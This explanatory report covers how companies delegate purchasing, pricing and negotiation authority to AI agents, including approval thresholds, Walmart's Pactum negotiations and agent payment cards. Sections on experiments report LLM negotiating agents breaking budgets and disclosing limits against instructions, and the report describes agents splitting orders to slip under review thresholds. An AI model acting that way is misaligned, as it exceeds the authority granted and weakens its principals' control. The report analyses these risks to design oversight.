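# Giving AI agents authority over purchasing, pricing and operations in companies

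## How companies delegate the power to spend and decide

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, payment or ordering systems. Companies have begun to let agents buy goods, set prices and change live systems without a person approving each action. For decades, companies have also used automated systems, which follow fixed rules or a statistical model, to price goods, reorder stock and trade shares. In both cases, the company has to decide how much the software may commit on its behalf, who checks the result, and who is responsible when the software buys the wrong thing or sells at the wrong price.

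Companies already face these questions with their staff. A company can act only through people, and any buyer, sales manager or finance director can sign for too much, pick a bad supplier or favor a friend's firm. Companies usually set written limits on what each employee may commit them to. Those limits are the natural starting point for agents. They long predate frameworks written specifically for agents, such as those from Singapore and the World Economic Forum.

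### The delegation-of-authority policy

A delegation-of-authority policy is a written table of who may commit a company to what, up to what value, and with whose approval. Authority starts with the board of directors, which passes part of it to the chief executive, who passes part of that further down. Employees commit the company when they spend its money, but also when they sign a lease, grant a discount or promise a delivery date. The table below is an invented example for a mid-sized manufacturer, with a row added for an AI agent.

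| Role | Type of commitment | Limit | Approver above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Supplies and services within budget | $2,000 per order | Department head |
| Department head | Purchases, and contracts of up to one year | $25,000 | Finance director |
| Sales manager | Discounts on the list price | 10% | Sales director |
| Finance director | Purchases, leases and longer contracts | $250,000 | Chief executive |
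| Chief executive | Any commitment within the annual budget | $2 million | Board of directors |
| AI purchasing agent | Reorders of listed items from approved suppliers | $500 per order | Office manager |

The agent's row is its mandate, the set of acts it may carry out without asking, with limits on value, category, time and counterparty (the other side of a transaction, here the supplier). This mandate limits the value of an order, the kind of goods and the choice of supplier. It does not limit how much the agent may order in a day or a month, which matters a good deal once the agent works quickly.

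Value limits give little protection against someone who controls both sides of a transaction. A clerk who can register a supplier, order from it and pay it can invent a supplier and pay himself, keeping every invoice below his limit. Companies therefore add segregation of duties, the rule that whoever requests or makes a commitment may not also approve, pay or record it. Fraud then requires two people to collude, and the second person can also catch honest mistakes.

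Companies can easily lose this protection by accident when they use agents, because much of an agent's appeal is that it can run a whole process from order to payment. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper on when an agent's output may become an act of the institution, Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out that a company can allow two steps separately but forbid them together. For example, a user may be allowed to draft a payment instruction and to approve payments, but not to do both in one workflow. Checking each step against the agent's permissions will not catch this, so the company has to check the whole sequence. Making a second agent the approver doesn't help much if both agents run on the same model and read the same documents, because the approver is then likely to repeat any misreading that led to the order.

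For transactions that are small but unusual, companies also need an escalation rule, a condition under which the agent must stop and pass the decision to a named person. An experienced clerk who notices that a supplier's bank account has changed will usually telephone before paying without being told to, but for an agent someone has to write the condition down. Armesto and Kolb work through the case of an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves, and most of the conditions they set concern something other than price. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare difference exceeds $200 or there is a visa risk. Even when it acts alone, it may only place a hold on the fare and draft a notice to the traveler. If an escalation fails, it must release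 the hold.

### Capability, access and authorization

Discussions of agents often confuse what an agent can do, what its access permits, and what the company has authorized. Capability is the agent's skill at tasks such as comparing two quotations or drafting a sound contract clause. Access is the range of actions that the company's software will carry out at the agent's request, which depends on passwords, keys and system settings. Authorization is the company's decision about which of those actions the agent may perform on the company's behalf.

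An agent often has one of the three without the others. Armesto and Kolb describe a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause without having authority to send it, and a security agent that identifies a compromised computer but may not delete the data on it. Chandra makes the same point in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, arguing that no sensible company would give a new employee control of supplier records, payments and disputes because of one brilliant interview. Chandra runs an AI company and the article is opinion, but the comparison holds. A good score on a test of purchasing skill is evidence of capability, but it doesn't determine how much the agent should be free to spend.

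The gap between access and authorization causes more trouble because people don't notice it until something goes wrong. Suppose the agent in the table above logs in to the ordering system with the office manager's account. The company has authorized the agent to spend up to $500 an order, but the account allows $2,000, and the lower limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.

A spending limit written only in the agent's instructions is a soft limit. The agent may misread it, lose track of it in a long task, or mistake text in a supplier's email for a new instruction. A hard limit is enforced by a system outside the agent, and the agent cannot raise it. Chandra recommends backing any spending instruction with a payment system that rejects unauthorized transactions, and giving the agent only the access its task requires. If an agent with a separate account capped at $500 misreads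 its instructions and tries to spend more, the system rejects the payment and the company loses nothing.

Hard limits work for things a computer can check without judgment, such as amounts, named suppliers, product codes and hours of the day. A payment system with a $500 limit can refuse an order for $501, but it can't determine whether the company needed the goods. For that, the company still depends on the agent's instructions and on a person reviewing some of the orders, and it has to decide how many to review.

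### Working out the approval threshold

An approval threshold is the value or risk level above which a person must approve an action in advance. A company can pick a round number or calculate the threshold from what a review costs and what it saves.

Let V be the value of a transaction and p the chance that the transaction is wrong. If it is wrong, the company loses a share s of the value. A reviewer who looks at a wrong transaction catches it with chance d. The review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the occasional good purchase that the reviewer turns down. On average, then, a review saves p × s × d × V, and it pays for itself when

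p × s × d × V > c

Dividing both sides by p × s × d gives the threshold, the value above which review is worth having:

V > c / (p × s × d)

In an illustrative case, a review costs $40, which covers perhaps half an hour of someone's time and a short delay. The agent gets 2% of purchases wrong (p), a wrong purchase loses half its value (s), and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors (d). A review then saves an average of p × s × d = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 cents per dollar of purchase. Dividing $40 by 0.008 gives $5,000, so below that value the company is better off skipping the review and accepting the agent's mistakes.

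This threshold rises to $20,000 if the agent improves and its error rate falls to 0.5%. It also rises to $20,000 if the agent stays the same but the reviewer gets worse, catching 20% of errors instead of 80%. The table shows the combined cost of review and expected losses from errors for a $10,000 purchase in each case.

| Case | Error rate (p) | Errors caught (d) | Threshold | Expected cost of a $10,000 purchase |
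|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | $5,000 | $60 |
| Better agent | 0.5% | 80% | $20,000 | $25 |
| Weaker review | 2% | 20% | $20,000 | $100 |

At the starting point, a reviewer checks the purchase for $40, and the errors he misses cost another $20 on average. With the better agent, the company skips the review and expects to lose $25. With the weaker reviewer, it also skips the review, because the review would now save less than $40, and it expects to lose the full $100. So a high threshold may reflect a reliable agent or a review process that has nearly stopped working. A company that raises its threshold because "the reviews never find anything" should check whether the agent makes few errors or the reviewers miss them.

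Ordinary working conditions make reviewers less effective. Chandra describes an employee who faces hundreds of approval requests with little context, a demanding productivity target and little chance to challenge the system. This means d depends partly on the threshold. If a cautious company lowers the threshold to $1,000, its reviewers receive many more requests and give each one less attention. d then falls for large purchases as well as small ones, so beyond some point a lower threshold provides less safety.

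The error rate, p, is also hard to know. A company learns it mainly by checking purchases, so if nobody checks those below the threshold, the estimate of p for them slowly goes out of date. The practical solution is to check a small random sample of these purchases, even though each check costs more than it is expected to save.

### The federal micro-purchase threshold

The United States government has had a rule of this kind since 1994. Federal buyers may make purchases up to a set value, called the micro-purchase threshold, without asking for competing quotations, provided they consider the price reasonable. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.203 Purchase guidelines* (2026) explains that the administrative cost of verifying that a price is reasonable may more than offset the savings from catching overpricing. In the notation above, c may exceed p × s × d × V.

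Under the same guideline, the buyer must still verify the price if the buyer suspects, or has information, that it may not be reasonable (for instance, because the last purchase cost less), or if no comparable price is readily available. Both conditions work as escalation rules. Suspicion means that p is higher than usual for this purchase, and without comparable prices the buyer has little basis for estimating p.

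The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a final rule adjusting purchasing limits for inflation, raised the general threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025. Lower limits apply to construction under federal wage rules ($2,000) and services under the equivalent labor standards ($2,500). For emergencies, military contingencies and defense against certain attacks, the threshold rises to $25,000 inside the country and $40,000 outside, presumably because delay does more harm in those cases. From 2022 to 2024, agencies made an average of about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less, and the increase brought roughly 49,000 more, or 9%, under the general threshold.

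The $15,000 figure came from the consumer price index, not from weighing the cost of review against the risk of overpricing, although that trade-off does justify having a threshold. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* shows the threshold starting at $2,500 in December 1994 and rising with inflation to $3,000 in 2006 and $3,500 in 2015. A separate rule written to increase the thresholds raised it to $10,000 in 2020. Companies that set a limit once and then adjust it by habit likewise end up with a number whose original reasons nobody has checked for years.

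A legislative proposal published in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for other agencies, would raise the threshold much further, to $25,000 at once, $50,000 in October 2027 and $100,000 after September 2030. GSA mainly argues that this would reduce the work of reviewing small purchases. They can go through on a government card, often on the same day, while trained contracting officers work on larger contracts. GSA says the full increase would simplify more than 500,000 transactions a year. Congress did not enact a similar proposal in 2025.

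If checking a price cost $150, for illustration, the formula would justify a threshold of $15,000 where checks save 1% of the value of purchases, but a threshold of $100,000 only where they save 0.15%. The proposal therefore depends on how much checks save, yet the justification for the increase contains no estimate of what they save now. Purchases under $15,000 made up only 4% of federal spending in fiscal year 2024, so an error in the present threshold cannot cost much. An error at $100,000 could cost a good deal more.

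The guideline quoted above comes from the codified regulation, which the government is rewriting. GSA has told its own buyers to follow a new version of Part 13 instead of the codified one. A comparison published by the law firm Schwabe (2025) shows that micro-purchases have their own subpart in Part 12 of the rewritten rules.

### Where the formula fails

The threshold formula treats each purchase as an independent risk. That is a fair approximation for a person who places a few orders a day. An agent is more likely to repeat the same mistake many times, because one wrong entry in a price list or a misread instruction affects every order that depends on it.

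Suppose an agent will place 1,000 orders of $400 each, and there is a 2% chance that it has the wrong specification for all of them. Each order is far below the $5,000 threshold, and reviewing it for its own sake would save $3.20 on average and cost $40. But if the specification is wrong, the company loses $200,000, half of what it spends on the 1,000 orders. A reviewer who checks the first order and has an 80% chance of catching the fault saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $3,200 on average, for the same $40. The first order of a new kind is therefore worth reviewing almost regardless of its price, as is the first order after someone changes the agent's model, instructions or data. This matters most in tail spend, the many small purchases from many suppliers that make up a minor share of a company's spending, because nearly all of these orders fall below the threshold.

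Buyers can also get around the threshold by splitting an order. A buyer who needs $12,000 of equipment and wants no questions can place three orders of $4,000. The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids federal buyers to break a requirement above the micro-purchase threshold into several smaller purchases. An agent told to obtain the equipment may split the order without intending to evade the threshold, because the system refuses a $12,000 order but accepts smaller ones. A written rule against splitting is a soft limit. To make it a hard limit, the system can add up orders by supplier and type of goods over, say, thirty days and apply the threshold to the total.

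The formula also treats the price of an act as a guide to the damage it can do. This works for office chairs but not for many other acts. Some of the most dangerous ones have no price at all, such as deleting records or changing the bank account to which the company pays a supplier. Chandra gives the example of a purchasing agent told to keep a factory supplied at the lowest cost. The agent finds a cheaper vendor, changes the order and speeds up the payment. Every step serves its objective, but the vendor may need an additional quality check, the larger order may not fit in the warehouse, and the payment may have bypassed an approval.

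The fix is to replace s × V, the part of the price at risk, with L, the whole loss a mistake would cause. Review is then worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c. With the starting numbers, that means when L is above $2,500, whatever the price of the act. Armesto and Kolb use a similar idea in their "delegation envelope", the set of actions an institution has approved in advance. An act falls inside it only if the agent has understood the task, used admissible evidence, followed a permitted method and held the necessary authority. The more severe the act, the more confidence is required on all four counts. They present this as a framework for testing, report no results from a working system, and don't quantify the required confidence.

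If a review costs $40 and catches 80% of errors, an act that could lose the company $2,500 can go without review if the agent is right 98% of the time. An act that could lose $250,000 can go without review only if the agent is right 99.98% of the time. To establish that with 95% confidence, a company would need to observe about 15,000 such acts without an error. No company has that record for an act it performs a few times a year. For rare and severe acts, it is therefore more sensible to require approval by type, regardless of amount: a new supplier, a change of bank details, a deletion, or a contract that the company cannot cancel.

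### Maximum exposure and the cumulative cap

Even a well-chosen threshold limits only one transaction. What a company can lose before anyone intervenes depends also on how fast the agent works and how long the fault goes unnoticed:

maximum exposure = limit per transaction × transactions per hour × hours until detection

The agent in the sample table has a limit of $500 per order. If it can place 60 orders an hour and a fault that starts in the evening goes unnoticed for eight hours, the company's exposure is $500 × 60 × 8, or $240,000. These figures are illustrative but not extreme, since an order a minute is slow for software. An employee with the same limit who needs ten minutes per order could commit at most $24,000 in an eight-hour day, and would probably suspect a problem well before then. Companies could rely on transaction limits for employees partly because people are slow, but the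 same limit leaves most of an agent's exposure uncontrolled.

A cumulative cap limits the total an agent may commit over a period, whereas a transaction limit applies to each purchase separately. A faulty agent that places a $500 order every minute would reach a cap of $5,000 a day after ten minutes, and could commit nothing more that day, however late the company discovered the fault. If the fault went unnoticed for three full days, the company would have committed $15,000, compared with $2.16 million without the cap. The company can therefore limit its exposure without having to guess how fast the agent might run.

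For such a cap to work, the payment or ordering system has to keep the running total, because an agent that loses track of its own spending cannot enforce a limit on it. The cap also has to cover all agents that draw on the same budget, since twenty agents with separate caps of $5,000 a day can commit $100,000 a day. It should be somewhat above normal spending, so that reaching it is rare enough to be a useful warning. If an agent reaches it every day, someone will start approving the extra spending without checking it. When an agent reaches the cap, the case should go to a named person with the power to suspend the agent. Suspension prevents further orders, but as Chandra notes, it does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

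## Walmart's automated negotiations with small suppliers

Walmart uses software from Pactum, a Californian company with Estonian founders, to renegotiate contracts with small suppliers. The software exchanges messages with a person at the supplier, makes and answers offers, and closes the deal without approval from a Walmart buyer. Walmart gave the software a very narrow mandate at first and has widened it over several years.

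### Why companies delegate tail spend first

Most large companies spend about 80% of their purchasing budget with 20% of their suppliers. The rest of the budget is called tail spend. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, buyers normally negotiate only with the major suppliers and offer the others a standard contract to accept or refuse. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in.

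Suppose a supplier sells a company $10,000 of goods a year and a buyer could win a 3% discount, worth $300. If the buyer needs eight hours at $60 an hour to prepare, negotiate and redraft the contract, the company spends $480 to save $300. Contracts of this size are common among small suppliers. Genuine Cable Group, an American company with 1,200 employees, has tens of thousands of suppliers and some deals worth only $10,000 a year.

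Mistakes on such contracts also cost little. If the software concedes 2% too much on a $10,000 contract, the company loses $200. Having thousands of similar contracts spreads out the cost of setting up the software and gives the company enough results to learn how often the software makes mistakes.

The strongest reason to use software to negotiate with small suppliers is that companies usually don't negotiate with them at all, so even mediocre software can improve on the standard contract. The argument is weaker for larger suppliers, because at some point the software starts to replace a buyer who was doing the job well. A company that hands a major contract to software risks getting a worse deal than its best buyer would have won.

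Automated negotiation is also not worthwhile for contracts below a certain size. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes two Pactum pricing plans. One costs $120,000 a year for the license, plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. At a 3% saving, a company needs a contract worth $20,000 a year to recover a $600 fee in the first year, and one worth about $217,000 a year to recover a $6,500 fee, excluding the license. The other plan suits small contracts better because it charges 25% of the first year's gains and deducts the license fee from that share.

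### How the software negotiates

Walmart's staff make the main decisions before a negotiation starts. Buyers and the heads of the business units that pay for the goods choose which suppliers to approach. In the first trial, these were existing suppliers of "goods not for resale", such as shopping carts, fleet services and store equipment, so the software could not choose new ones. A bad deal on carts would also do limited harm, since Walmart would overpay slightly but still have goods on its shelves.

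The staff then set the bounds. Kahn says a customer works through a series of questions with Pactum's negotiation experts. The questions cover the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees the company wants, the concessions it would trade for them, and the terms it will not accept. A company might offer to pay a supplier 30 days sooner in return for a discount. It might also give up its right to end the contract at any time and accept 60 days' written notice instead, or offer the supplier a chance to sell it more products. Each trade needs a value in advance so that the software can determine whether a discount is large enough to justify faster payment.

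Next, the software contacts the supplier's representative through a text chat. It asks questions and presents alternatives, and the representative's choices show which terms matter most to the supplier. A supplier short of cash will probably choose early payment over a longer notice period. The software looks for the combination of terms worth most to Walmart that the supplier will still accept. The representative can make a counteroffer and take time to think, because no human buyer is waiting to move on to another meeting.

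If the two sides find terms within the bounds, the software closes the agreement. A person or another system must then enter the new terms in the company's ordering and payment records, or the company will keep paying the old price. In March 2026, Pactum (2026) announced an agent that works inside common purchasing systems, such as SAP and Coupa, where companies keep such records.

People at Walmart chose the suppliers, set the value of each concession and the limits the software could not cross, and handled negotiations with the most important suppliers themselves. The software made the individual offers and accepted the final terms. Walmart also requires its buyers to consider automating every negotiation, but a buyer can refuse by recording a reason, so the decision to delegate stays with someone who knows the supplier.

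MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs lead to the same result, and concludes that surprises are impossible. If fixed rules outside the conversation set the bounds, nothing a supplier writes can change them. But a company can still be surprised by its own mistake. If someone enters the wrong value for early payment, the software will apply it in every negotiation, and it can run 2,000 at once. Checking the first few agreements in each category would catch such an error with little effort.

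Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that the system tries different tactics and improves with each negotiation. Because it has some freedom within fixed bounds, the software falls between an automated system and an AI agent. Its record is therefore only a partial guide to agents that write their own offers.

Kahn notes that a supplier cannot get a better deal from a chatbot, as it might from a human buyer, by taking it out to dinner or inviting it to play golf. The people who choose the suppliers and set the chatbot's bounds can still do favors for friends, so a company should still have different people handle payment.

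### The Canadian pilot and the later figures

Walmart Canada tested the system in a three-month pilot in 2021. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the pilot's design and results from the article by Van Hoek and colleagues, first published in Harvard Business Review in November 2022. The pilot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, Pactum, and representatives of Walmart's finance, treasury and legal departments. Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers and did so with 64%, in an average of 11 days. It saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

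Accounts differ on what the 64% refers to. The Association for Supply Chain Management's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* gives it as a share of the suppliers that took part, which would mean about 57 agreements out of 89. Talking Logistics, quoting the Harvard Business Review article, gives it as a share of 100 invited suppliers, which would mean 64 agreements and a success rate of about 72% among the 89 participants. The second reading is preferable because it follows the original account.

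Walmart then took the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, and reported results improved.

| Stage | Suppliers reaching agreement | Reported gain for Walmart | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pilot, 2021 | 64% | 1.5% savings | Harvard Business Review article |
| Several countries, by late 2022 | 68% | 3% savings | Harvard Business Review article for the 68%, Pactum for the 3% |
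| Wider use, by 2023 | Not reported | 7% to 10% savings | MIT Sloan Management Review |

The 3% comes from a Pactum press release, which PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* summarizes. Rand had already told Kahn in April 2021 that customers such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% "in profitability" from each deal. That range may include the value of better payment terms, so it isn't comparable with the savings in the table.

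Reported savings may have risen because Walmart improved its bounds, because it moved on to larger suppliers with more room to cut prices, or because the definition of a saving changed. MIT Sloan Management Review also reports that Walmart International gained at least 5% on over $7 billion of automated negotiations. These include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a chatbot performs when it negotiates with one supplier at a time.

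### How far to trust the savings

Most of these figures come from people with an interest in the result. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article with three others, was Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, and Pactum sells the software. Neither had much reason to publish the results of a disappointing pilot, though their figures may well be accurate.

The published results also include no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.5% came from the negotiations. Some suppliers might have cut their prices anyway, and others might have given a small discount in reply to a form letter. Walmart could have taken 200 similar suppliers, had the chatbot negotiate with a random half, and compared what it paid the two groups a year later. A supplier could also accept a lower price now and make up the difference later through a price increase or slower service.

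The 1.5% average also covers only the spending that Walmart negotiated. If the 100 invited suppliers had contracts of equal size and the 1.5% applies to the 64 that agreed, Walmart saved 0.96% across the whole group. On $10 million of spending, that is $96,000 before Pactum's fees. This is still worth having if the alternative was no savings, but a company that budgets for 1.5% of all its spending with small suppliers will save less than it planned.

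Pactum's more recent *Capture savings your team could never reach* advertises more than 50,000 supplier negotiations and more than $21 million in discounts, including discounts for early payment, or roughly $420 per negotiation. No company would assign a buyer to save $420, so the figure supports the case for automation, but it also suggests that much of the benefit lies in payment terms.

Longer payment terms differ from other savings because the supplier has to finance them. Pactum calculates that taking ten more days to pay on $1 billion of spending frees about $27 million of cash for the buyer. The suppliers must find the same amount. Pactum reports a median extension of 30 days among suppliers that agreed to longer terms. A supplier with $100,000 of annual sales to the buyer would then be owed about $8,200 more at any given time. If it borrows that money at 10%, it pays about $820 a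 year in interest, or 0.8% of those sales, on top of any discount it gives.

A large buyer can usually borrow more cheaply than a small supplier. At 5% interest, the same 30 days are worth only about $410 to the buyer, so the two companies together lose $410 a year. If the buyer instead pays 30 days sooner in return for a $600 discount, it gains about $190 and the supplier gains about $220. The software can find such trades if the staff who set its bounds allow them, and MIT Sloan Management Review reports that some Walmart suppliers received earlier payment, better termination conditions or opportunities for growth. If the software's target rewards longer payment terms in every deal, it will favor trades that cost suppliers more than the buyer gains.

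Suppliers have nevertheless rated the system well. About 75% preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review, citing the Harvard Business Review article, reports that in follow-up surveys 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Pactum's press release says 83% found it easy to use. The 67% figure is more reliable because it comes from a better source and a more detailed breakdown.

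The survey results call for as much caution as the reported savings. A small supplier that depends on Walmart has good reason to speak well of its software, and suppliers that refused to negotiate may not have answered the surveys. Many respondents were also comparing the chatbot with a buyer who had never had time for them. ASCM cautions that less flexible terms may be unfair to suppliers. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Pactum's customers describes difficulties maintaining supplier relationships.

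### How the mandate had grown by 2026

By the time the Harvard Business Review article appeared, Walmart had begun to relax its original restrictions and was using the system to negotiate transport rates, contracts with some mid-tier suppliers and purchases of some goods for resale. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) described Walmart's use of AI to agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) reported that Walmart had deployed Pactum "at scale" for payment terms and price discounts.

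The mandate has therefore widened by country, category and size of supplier. These accounts give no value limit, so it is less clear how much the largest permitted deal has grown. Goods for resale also carry different risks. If negotiations over a popular low-margin item fail, the store may run out of it, and a price error affects what customers pay. A company that extends a mandate from carts to groceries should recalculate the loss from a mistake instead of keeping the old limit.

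Maersk, the Danish shipping group, gives its negotiation software less authority than Walmart does. The software negotiates inland freight, but Revilla and Saenz report that a human expert approves the final agreement. They call this the semi-autonomous stage and place Walmart at the fully autonomous stage. Maersk's approach takes more staff time, but it gives the expert a last chance to notice a bad deal if they read the agreement before approving it.

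Honeywell, an American industrial group, appears to let the software handle some fairly large deals. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* reports that Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations, managed over $500 million of spending through the system, and saved $65,000 in a single negotiation with no buyer involved. Pactum gives average savings of 5.2% when there is one supplier and 11% when several compete. At those rates, a $65,000 saving implies a contract of between roughly $590,000 and $1.25 million. The contract could have been smaller if the discount was unusually deep, but it was hardly a typical tail purchase. These figures come from Pactum, which sells the software and naturally chose a successful example.

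The software is also taking on work before the negotiation. Pactum's new agent checks purchase requests against contracts, preferred suppliers and approved price lists, and can correct discrepancies itself or flag them to a buyer. It then decides whether a request is worth negotiating and, if so, activates other agents to negotiate it. Buyers can still choose to negotiate themselves. If they don't, the same vendor's software may correct a request, judge it compliant and agree the price, steps a company would normally divide between employees. A separate system should at least record every correction, and a person should check a sample of them.

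A June interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) presents Pactum as a way to reach suppliers that nobody negotiates with, but says that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment. Each company must decide where to draw that line, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies as still working out how much authority the software should have.

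### Experiments with agents that negotiate freely

Agents built on language models can write any offer, so fixed trades no longer guarantee that they stay within bounds. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well such agents obey a budget. They had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They gave the buyer a budget and instructed it to reject any deal above that amount. They gave the seller a wholesale cost and instructed it not to sell for less.

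The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, the only correct outcome was to walk away. Across all five budgets, the rate at which buyers broke their budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers went below cost at rates between 0.31% and 7.91%. Buyers broke their budget only when it was below the retail price, where the limit could prevent a deal. That is when a company needs the limit, so the averages understate the problem.

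OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget 2.73% of the time, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A company that chooses a model by the discounts it wins may therefore get one that is worse at following its instructions.

These rates can't be applied directly to a working purchasing department, because the experiment used simulated negotiations, simple instructions and deliberately impossible budgets, and all nine models have had more capable successors. But even the lowest rate would produce about seven breaches in 2,000 negotiations, and o3's rate would produce about 55. To enforce a budget strictly, a company needs a separate program that checks each acceptance before the agent sends it, because a payment card that declines the charge later is too late if the supplier already has an agreement.

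Buying agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average price reduction was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budget than with the tightest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they had been instructed to avoid this, and then paid more than the retail price. Telling an agent the most it may spend is therefore unwise. The company can give it a target price and keep the real maximum in the program that checks acceptances. If no offer meets the target, the agent can pass the best one to a human buyer.

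Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested agents with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Each of 69 employees received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week in December 2025 without asking anyone to approve a deal. The employees carried out the trades from one version of the experiment, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A spending limit would not have prevented this, since the purchase was valid and the price was agreed.

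The researchers also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, they randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four versions, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

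Participants barely noticed the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic tested its own models on staff volunteers who had little at stake, and it notes that it would not recommend deploying agents this way. Still, because the models were randomly assigned, the experiment is better evidence of the model's effect than anything published about Walmart's pilot. It is also a reason for caution about Walmart's supplier surveys, since people can be satisfied with a negotiation and still get a poor price.

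Small suppliers may soon negotiate through their own AI agents, which will probably be cheaper than Walmart's. Zhu and colleagues tested negotiations between models of unequal strength. Buyers with a weak model paid 1% to 2% more than in negotiations between two strong models, but sellers with a weak model earned 7% to 14% less. If real contracts showed a similar pattern, a supplier could lose far more by using a weaker agent than the 1.5% that Walmart gained in Canada.

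## Corporate payment cards for AI agents

Walmart's software can negotiate only with suppliers that Walmart's staff have chosen, but an agent that shops online can buy from any seller that takes cards. A company using one therefore needs a limit that applies with every seller, and several financial companies now build that limit into the payment card.

When a buyer pays by card online, the seller's payment processor sends the card number, the amount and a code for the seller's line of business to the card's issuer, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer's software compares these details with the limits on the card and approves or declines the payment within seconds. The check runs on computers that the agent cannot reach, so the agent cannot override a spending limit on the card.

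### One purchase with Ramp's agent card

Ramp is an American company that supplies corporate cards and expense software. Its developer guide, *Agent Cards*, describes how an agent pays with a single-use card number. Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a $180 headset from an online shop. The employee has connected the agent to their Ramp account, where they can use a $1,000 fund for office equipment. A fund is a budget with a spending limit, and can also have rules on sellers and approvals.

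The agent finds the headset and picks the fund. According to Ramp's *Payments*, it confirms the seller, the total and the funding source before it buys. Ramp issues a new card number that works only at that seller and only up to $180. The agent enters the number at the checkout, and the number expires after the first authorization or 12 hours, whichever comes first. The agent then adds the receipt, a memo and the accounting code. The purchase appears as an ordinary transaction on the fund, and the log records that the agent acted on the employee's behalf.

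The $180 limit mainly protects the company from the shop and from thieves. If the shop tries to charge $250, the payment fails, and anyone who steals the number after the purchase gets nothing. The limit protects much less against the agent's own mistakes, because the agent requests the amount. An agent that mistakenly picks an $800 headset will request an $800 card, and the fund has enough money to cover it. The company should therefore put no more in the fund than it can afford to have the agent waste.

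The confirmation step might stop the $800 headset purchase, but Ramp describes confirmation as something the agent does. The step is therefore probably a soft limit, unless the fund's own rules require approval.

Ramp's agents have no separate identity. They use the funds and permissions of whoever connected them, so an agent that a finance director connects to buy one headset may be able to draw on every fund the director can use. Ramp lists approvals among the things connected agents can do, so a careless company could let one agent both make a purchase and approve it. To issue cards, an agent also needs the "spend_limits:write" permission, and the company should test whether this lets the agent raise the limit on a fund. It is safer to connect the agent through an account that can use only one small fund and cannot approve anything.

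An agent's access can also outlast its task. In Ramp's command-line tool, a session that allows purchases expires 24 hours after its last use, so an agent that uses the tool every day never loses access. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT supplier SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve one problem and forget to close them.

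Some purchases will fail even if the fund allows them. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 blocked categories of seller, including casinos, securities brokers, drug stores and dating services. These categories describe the seller's business, not the goods, so they block a payment to a casino but not the purchase of a gift card from a supermarket. The cards also don't support subscriptions or 3-D Secure, an identity check that affects online payments in Britain, India and much of Europe. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that the check looks for signs of a human, such as typing. If it finds none, it may send a passcode to the buyer's phone, which an agent usually can't receive.

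Ramp also offers early access to x402, a protocol that lets agents pay websites automatically in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency). These payments come from a separate wallet, and Ramp warns that card and fund controls do not necessarily apply to them. A company using x402 should assume that its agent can spend the wallet's whole balance.

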